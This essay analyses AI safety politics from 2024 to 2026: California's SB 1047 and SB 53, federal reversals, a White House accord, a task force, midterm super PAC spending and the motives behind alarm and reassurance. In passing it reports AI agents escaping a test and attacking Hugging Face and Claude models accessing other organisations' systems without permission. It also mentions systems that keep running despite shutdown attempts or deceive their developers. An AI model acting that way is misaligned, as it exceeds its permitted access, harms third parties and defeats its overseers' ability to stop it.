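California came closest to a tough law with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

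Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law based on the size of a model could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public false confidence. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He publicly accepted the danger and criticized how the bill was drafted, though people often count the veto as a defeat for those who feared AI catastrophe. Lobbying may have mattered more than the reasons he gave, but he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the preceding month, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted.

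Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend something better. Their report shaped SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million. The law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make audits mandatory.

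California went from a strict bill to a milder law within a year, as people who want calm drafting would recommend, and it didn't need the fear to go away first.

### What the change of tone removed

The change was sharper in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within days, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

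The revocation ended the federal duty to report large training runs, and nothing replaced it for the rest of the year. Much of the institutes' work continued under the new names. CAISI kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute kept testing new models, and in July 2025 it announced £15 million for alignment research.

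The British government said the renamed institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In this case, the turn against "AI safety" did not free up attention for present harms, since those were the harms the institute dropped.

The language of international declarations moved in the same direction. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley text with the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Bletchley had not produced binding rules either, so the two texts differ mostly in tone.

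### July to September 2026

The administration called the fear a hoax in September, but it had spent the summer working on some of the dangers. A June executive order set up voluntary testing of models before release, and the Commerce Department briefly suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 over its cyberattack abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about rules for frontier models. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules stayed private.

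Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident too, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies often took weeks or months to disclose such incidents, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

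Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He was 27 and had a junior post. Prospect points out that his warning contained nothing new, but suggests that it was the last straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that week that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable".

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

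Trump answered two days later in a series of posts. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", listed them with the Russia investigation and climate change as hoaxes, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic, according to Basu. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That afternoon he phoned in to a technology conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". He also argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China, and asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. That question is fair, but he used it to suggest bad faith and didn't answer the warning.

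Congress wasn't ready to regulate AI or to help it grow, though members had introduced dozens of bills to do one or the other (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. The most drastic proposal came a week later, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

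### From a hoax to a task force

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. By Mascellino's account it has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
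3. An independent external auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and sees that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust, and others complained that the language was vague. But the accord also included the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". It would be odd for a president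 who thinks the whole danger is invented to sign that. Still, his public position had not softened, and he said the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, according to Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’*.

A day later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The agency was examining whether they had broken laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and was likely to look at harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so despite the timing, the investigation did not begin as a response to September's alarm. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer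 Risks*, notes that the agency has not said whether it found any violations.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

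The task force quickly took a harder tone than the president. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He was considering making reports compulsory, and cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). He said that "if your product does that, you are responsible", and that companies could not escape blame by calling an agent autonomous.

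By 12 November the approach had changed again. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' version of a Bloomberg report, says task force officials recommended limiting companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months, and perhaps longer. They hoped companies would report more incidents if they faced less legal risk. The article describes this as a shift from threats to incentives.

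There is a case for the recommendation, since the companies' late disclosures suggest that they are slow to report their own failures. But if the government adopts it without also passing new rules, it will weaken the liability law that Jensen Huang was relying on instead of such rules.

A week earlier, the Justice Department had announced its own task force to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors are more familiar with this kind of misuse than with a model that attacks someone without instructions.

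### The midterms and the bills that followed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will hold at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't separate voters who were thinking of catastrophe from those thinking of electricity bills.

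Scott Wiener, whose bill Newsom vetoed, won a seat in the House. Other members are preparing bills, some far more drastic than others.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Require incident reports and audits, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it after certain catastrophes |
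| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley, Republican, and Chris Murphy, Democrat | Make companies liable for hacking by their agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

Opponents of alarm have proposals like this ban in mind, and its wording is open to criticism. The bill defines superintelligence by a set of abilities. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down. Existing models do the first, and several had done the second by September. If one ability were enough, the bill would ban products people use today, but if all were required, a far more capable system could escape the ban because its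 makers could still switch it off.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to attribute to panic. A Republican introduced it in June, before the Hugging Face attack and before Coxon resigned, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it in November to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

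By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Members had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state law at all, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump still resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Even a determined Democratic majority would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each house. That is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone takes part, so the Democrats are up to 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The president's views therefore matter a great deal, though he could still veto a bill if he had never used the word "hoax".

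In late November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that humanity might lose control of systems that improve themselves, and Democrats in Congress renewed their calls for a pause, Common Dreams reports. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, partly on the grounds that a pause would give Congress time to write good law. But a pause drastic enough to give Congress that time would itself be a law passed in a hurry.

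The administration met the accord's signatories again on 3 December and published deadlines. The companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees are to aim to meet by the same date (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

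### Did the states take over?

One prediction is that if the federal government dismisses fears of AI catastrophe and refuses to act, states may legislate on their own, creating an unplanned patchwork of rules. The timing seems to fit. California's SB 53 came eight months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The New York law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and takes effect in January 2027.

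But dismissal can't have started the push for state AI laws, because California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Colorado enacted its AI law while Biden was president and his officials were talking about catastrophic risk. A more basic cause is that Congress passed no general AI law under either president, and states often act when Congress doesn't. Illinois took up SB 315, and California has considered SB 813, which originally would have let state-approved private bodies certify models as safe. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits.

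The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

People who want a single, light set of national rules, such as Adam Thierer, have the most reason to regret this. Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one that states find acceptable, but that is hard to write while the president says AI needs no guardrails. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that the states' laws were increasing the pressure on Congress to act. Dismissing the fears in Washington may therefore have increased the concessions Congress will eventually have to make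 for states to accept a federal law. Democrats hold 30 governorships after the midterms, six more than before.

### Europe's odd sequence

The European Union passed the most extensive AI law, but fear of extinction had little to do with its origin. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. Legislators added duties for the most capable general models after ChatGPT appeared. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament, which was then negotiating the law, but the law's structure was already in place.

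The duties for general models began to apply in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

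So Europe kept its rules on severe risks from powerful models on schedule and delayed its rules on present harms. The simpler explanation is that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and businesses had complained about the cost, though critics of the existential-risk narrative might see their fears confirmed. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies, many of them European, while the rules for general models apply to only a handful.

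### What the companies promised

Companies' voluntary promises changed along with the politics. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including five of the six that later signed Trump's accord, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release any model they couldn't keep within those limits. The accord's four layers cover who checks a company's safeguards, not when the company should stop. Outside audits improve on a company's own word, but an auditor who confirms that controls work as designed may still have no say in whether a model should exist.

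SB 53 turned part of the Seoul promise into law by making large developers publish their safety frameworks. The federal government had lost interest in the promise but could not prevent this. Companies also acted voluntarily when an incident alarmed them. Keith reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September over safety concerns, though no American law required it to.

### Testing the explanations

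The table sets the main decisions beside what the government in question was saying about catastrophe at the time.

| Government | Message | Decision | Legal duty for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Catastrophe is possible | Testing institute | None |
| United States, 2023 | AI may threaten national security | Executive Order 14110 | Report the largest training runs |
| California, 2024 | The danger is real but the bill is badly designed | Veto of SB 1047 | None from this bill |
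| United States, 2025 | Too much "hand-wringing" | Order revoked, testing centre kept | Reporting duty ends |
| California, 2025 | Plan for catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| United States, autumn 2026 | "Hoax", then demands for responsibility | Accord, task force | None by early December |

What governments said about AI catastrophe only loosely predicted what they did. Britain took the fear seriously but imposed nothing on companies, and California's governor vetoed one bill and signed another without changing his stated view of the danger. Words and actions matched most clearly in the American reversal of January 2025, but party politics explains that at least as well. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and new presidents often revoke their predecessors' orders on their first day. Party explains legislation less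 well, since a Democrat vetoed SB 1047 and Republicans sponsored or co-sponsored two of the four federal bills.

Trump's own explanation is the race with China, which helps to explain why he rejects a pause. But Britain renamed its institute the same winter without any realistic hope of beating China to superintelligence. Competition with China can also produce restrictions, so lawmakers who fear losing to China can vote similarly to those who fear AI itself, though for opposite reasons. The AI measure most likely to pass in the last weeks of 2026 was a tighter limit on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers, which the leaders of both parties in the House wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. A scandal over Nvidia's business in China had increased support for it.

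Lobbying could explain why California's rules weakened between SB 1047 and SB 53, since the industry fought the first bill much harder. It explains the president's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 less well, because some of the most powerful AI companies were asking for one. Other companies wanted the opposite, so any explanation based on industry influence has to specify which part of the industry prevailed.

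The incidents probably best explain what the accord contains. Its clause on models that break into other systems describes what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had just done, and Clayton based his case for compulsory reporting on particular incidents. Extinction seems to have featured little in either. But the Hugging Face attack happened two and a half months before Trump signed, and he still called the danger a hoax in between. Coxon's resignation, the polls and new disclosures by OpenAI all came in the last month before the signing, which was five weeks before an election. Bloomberg reported in its coverage of the task force that public concern about catastrophic risk had grown until the administration could no longer ignore it. That is plausible, and if it is true, alarm influenced an administration that dismissed it, although the resulting accord was voluntary and the subject was one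 on which voters wanted action.

The effects of the hoax posts themselves are much harder to find. The administration opposed regulation and was working on testing both before and after them. The posts may have discouraged Republicans in Congress from supporting a bill, or officials from asking for staff, but nobody outside the government can see that yet.

### Which decisions can be judged

The events of 2026 provide a way to judge some of these decisions. A useful standard is whether a rule gave the government information it turned out to need, because we can assess that without knowing the chance of extinction.

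By this standard, ending the federal reporting duty without a replacement was a mistake, though a modest one. In 2026, twenty months after removing the only federal duty to report on the largest models, the administration was building a system for companies to report incidents. If Biden's order had stayed in force, officials would already have had an established reporting channel and some practice in using it. But the order required reports on training and tests rather than on break-ins, and it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

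SB 53 meets this standard less well than its reputation suggests. Most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone or deceiving its own developer would probably fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this made a disaster more likely, and would have given companies 72 hours to report it instead of 15 days. On this point, the vetoed bill suited 2026 better than the law that replaced it. The veto may still have been right overall, because SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to lawsuits and audits whose costs nobody has measured, and California can amend SB 53's definition.

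Keeping the testing institutes was a good decision under both American presidents. They cost little and found real flaws, and their work is useful whether or not AI threatens human survival. Keeping them also shows that a government can talk dismissively about safety and still fund some safety work, as long as the work has a name the new leadership likes.

The accord can't be judged before its deadlines. If the companies have hired auditors by the end of December, and the auditors publish findings that embarrass a company, self-policing will look better than its critics expected. The European delay will be easier to assess once the postponed rules apply and it is clear whether the extra time produced usable standards. A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that Trump was right to refuse a pause.

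## Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

People on each side of the AI dispute attribute the other side's message to money. Hong reports that Jensen Huang said AI executives who warn of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him, given that his company profits from AI. Both suspicions are reasonable, and both could be correct. Comparing the two sides fairly means examining what everyone involved stands to gain, what they have spent, which rules they have sought, and whether those rules would help them.

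### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of doubt about superintelligence. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicised scepticism has some other purpose, such as stopping a law. A speaker can have both aims at once.

Baum's main precedent is the tobacco strategy. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that might lead the government to curb smoking. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. A company that does this only has to persuade officials that the science is unsettled and that they shouldn't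 regulate until it is settled. Other industries later did the same with acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals.

Baum thought the tobacco industry's strategy of casting doubt on risks could work even better for AI. Many of the people best placed to judge the dangers of superintelligence work for the companies that might build it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco were not the ones who studied whether it caused cancer. And if building superintelligence is itself the danger, nobody can safely run an experiment to find out how dangerous it is.

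Researchers may also play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. AI scientists had lost grants after grand predictions failed, and Richard Smalley had similar worries about nanotechnology when he attacked Drexler's assemblers. Baum expected this motive to matter less while AI was booming, because the field didn't need to defend its value.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they rarely attacked the scholars they disagreed with. One exception was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and then apologised for it. Baum also granted that politicised scepticism might be correct, or might prevent a bad regulation.

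### Money in the 2026 elections

Opponents of strict AI regulation now have plenty of money for advertising. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. They took their method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and helping friendly candidates in both parties. Supporters of regulation set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later.

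The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report from just after the elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
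| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost. The number of winners is a poor measure of either group's influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

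Public First therefore spent more on these elections than its opponents, by its own count. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning. On the other side, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave much more in total, contributing $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), though not all of it was about AI.

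Leading the Future campaigns against strict regulation, which isn't the same as casting doubt on catastrophe. On 16 September, two days after Trump's hoax posts, the group announced $2 million of advertising for Republican Senate candidates. Its strategist talked about "embracing innovation" and protecting workers, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports, and didn't mention extinction. A donor can also want light rules and still think extinction quite possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement in 2023, and its president, Brockman, helped pay for the network that defeated Bores. After that race, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give.

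People now talk about their opponents in a way that is closer to what Baum feared. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", whereas Etzioni had apologised for a much milder remark. But Baum's definition depends on the speaker's intention, and Trump may well believe what he wrote.

### What Nvidia stands to lose

Nvidia's interest in reassurance is easier to see. Demand for AI chips has raised its market value to $5.3 trillion, and slower AI development would probably reduce that demand. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after several AI executives called for a slowdown, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Huang also wants to sell more chips in China, and American restrictions on those sales are easier to defend if people think advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands.

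Huang told CBS News that Nvidia's success depends on the industry deploying AI safely, so its value would fall if AI were no longer deployed safely. A serious accident could indeed bring strict laws and frighten customers away. But Nvidia has less interest in safety than the public does, because it earns money on every chip it sells before an accident, and other people would suffer most of the harm.

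### Baptists and bootleggers

The main charge against people who sound the alarm is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Andreessen's 2023 essay compares this to Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of that fear. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), Andreessen said big companies "want a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the business without large teams of lawyers and policy staff.

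Suppose complying with a rule costs any AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million, so the big company might welcome the rule. The advantage disappears if the rule exempts small developers. California's SB 1047 would have done that, and some of the biggest companies opposed it. The theory fits a general licensing system better than it fits the laws that states have written.

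The Baptists and bootleggers argument also applies to Andreessen. His venture capital firm, a16z, cites it to explain why the firm built a political programme to defend start-ups. But a16z invests in start-ups and would profit if they faced fewer rules. It may sincerely want to protect small companies, but it would make the same argument if it cared only about its investments.

### Which rules the companies wanted

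Huang made a more specific accusation, that AI companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". In at least one case he was right. OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield developers of frontier models from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Fortune (2026). It would not protect a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its spokesman called a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

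OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it wanted protection from liability, but not that its warnings are false. A company that privately thought such disasters were impossible would have little reason to seek that protection, except perhaps to reassure investors.

Anthropic's own proposals would help it in other ways. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes its main terms:

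- Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.
- Independent evaluators would assess companies and their models from time to time.
- The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control.
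- The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's approval to suspend a model, and no other agency could stop one independently.
- Federal rules would replace state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

The duties would cost Anthropic money, but the limits on the government would protect it. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. This requirement is defensible, because a government could otherwise use suspensions to punish companies it dislikes, and Senate negotiators were also considering a role for the courts. It would still be naive to treat the draft as disinterested advice. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and that its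 list of risks leaves out harms such as fraud. Critics of the existential-risk narrative complain about this kind of omission.

Both camps have an interest in overriding state laws. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour a single national framework, and Anthropic's draft would also replace some state rules. A House bill of June 2026 offered something to each side by combining twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

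Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors can coordinate on safety without breaking the law against collusion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest companies. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can keep prices high, and outsiders may find it hard to tell such a deal from an agreement to develop AI more slowly. On the other hand, a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. An exemption for sharing test results and reports of dangerous behaviour would be much harder to abuse than one for agreeing on the pace of development.

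### A billion dollars from worried donors

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed philanthropists more than companies for Americans' distrust of AI. In November 2025 he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured it with "propaganda money". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counted hundreds of groups working on existential risk and estimated that a small circle of donors had given them more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was by far the largest donor.

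Concentrated funding matters because a hundred organisations that depend on one donor are not a hundred independent voices. But the $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on propaganda. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what the donors achieved. Americans also worry more about jobs and children than about extinction, which would be surprising if donors worried about extinction had shaped their opinions.

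The donors don't obviously profit from strict rules, though some have had ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)*, the New York Times reported that Sacks had helped shape policies that benefited his friends and many of his investments, but did not accuse him of breaking the law.

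### The tobacco strategy in reverse

Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. They flood the debate with possible future harm instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules the companies had designed in the United States. By his account, she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

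Baum had also written that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental virtues.

Most of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing, and sincere executives might have behaved the same way, because each could want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone. The final AI Act also includes additional duties for the most capable general models, which these companies make. Companies may have found the extinction narrative useful, but they didn't invent it, since Bostrom and Russell had raised the alarm years before there were any chatbots to protect from regulation.

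### Warnings that attracted builders

Alarm could also advertise AI companies' products, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who sincerely feared AI helped create the companies they now want to restrain. By telling everyone that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, they persuaded ambitious people to build it.

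He gives these examples:

- Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met the company's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another donor worried about AI, also invested early.
- Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped to found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
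- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing ideas about alignment. FTX, a company run by a major donor to work on existential risk, soon invested $500 million.
- From 2015, AI companies recruited staff at conferences for effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk.

This history is good evidence that alarm brought money and talent into AI. It is harder to say how much alarm sped up the technology, since other companies were also working on AI and might have hired the same people. Landau-Taylor says he put the objection to leaders of the movement in 2013. They agreed that their warnings might inspire people to build AI faster, but offered no argument that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

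Like the editors of *Nature*, Landau-Taylor expects alarm about AI to make governments build it, with Washington doing so for military purposes. But Trump wants to win the AI race and calls the danger a hoax, so a government can race to build AI without fearing it. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and his argument is a serious problem mainly for people who do expect it.

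By autumn 2026, warning of AI catastrophe had become a poor way to advertise AI. Share prices fell after the calls for a slowdown, and two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. A company that only wanted customers could have chosen a less damaging message.

### How much a motive should count

Huang profits from saying that AI won't end the world, but that doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of Amodei's warnings. Anyone can examine an argument about training data or off switches without trusting the person who makes it, but trust matters when a speaker asks people to believe something they can't check, such as what an unreleased model can do or what executives say in private.

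In those cases it helps to ask what the speaker would have said if the truth were different. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a chip maker would call AI safe if it were safe, and a 90% chance if it were dangerous. A listener who initially thought AI had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to only about 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85) after hearing the chip maker call it safe. If the chances were 80% and 20% for someone without a stake, the same listener should move to 80%. These figures are invented, but the same method applies to a company that gains from sounding worried.

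Statements against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Huang's admission that safety concerns are legitimate is more informative than his "0%". Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill is fairly good evidence that the company doesn't simply want to escape liability, although it may also have wanted to look better than OpenAI.

Disclosure would make these judgements easier. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. It adds that supporters of regulation have a transparency problem too. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. A law could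 require every group that campaigns on AI to name its large donors, and require companies to publish the draft bills they give to legislators so that voters could see them without waiting for a leak.

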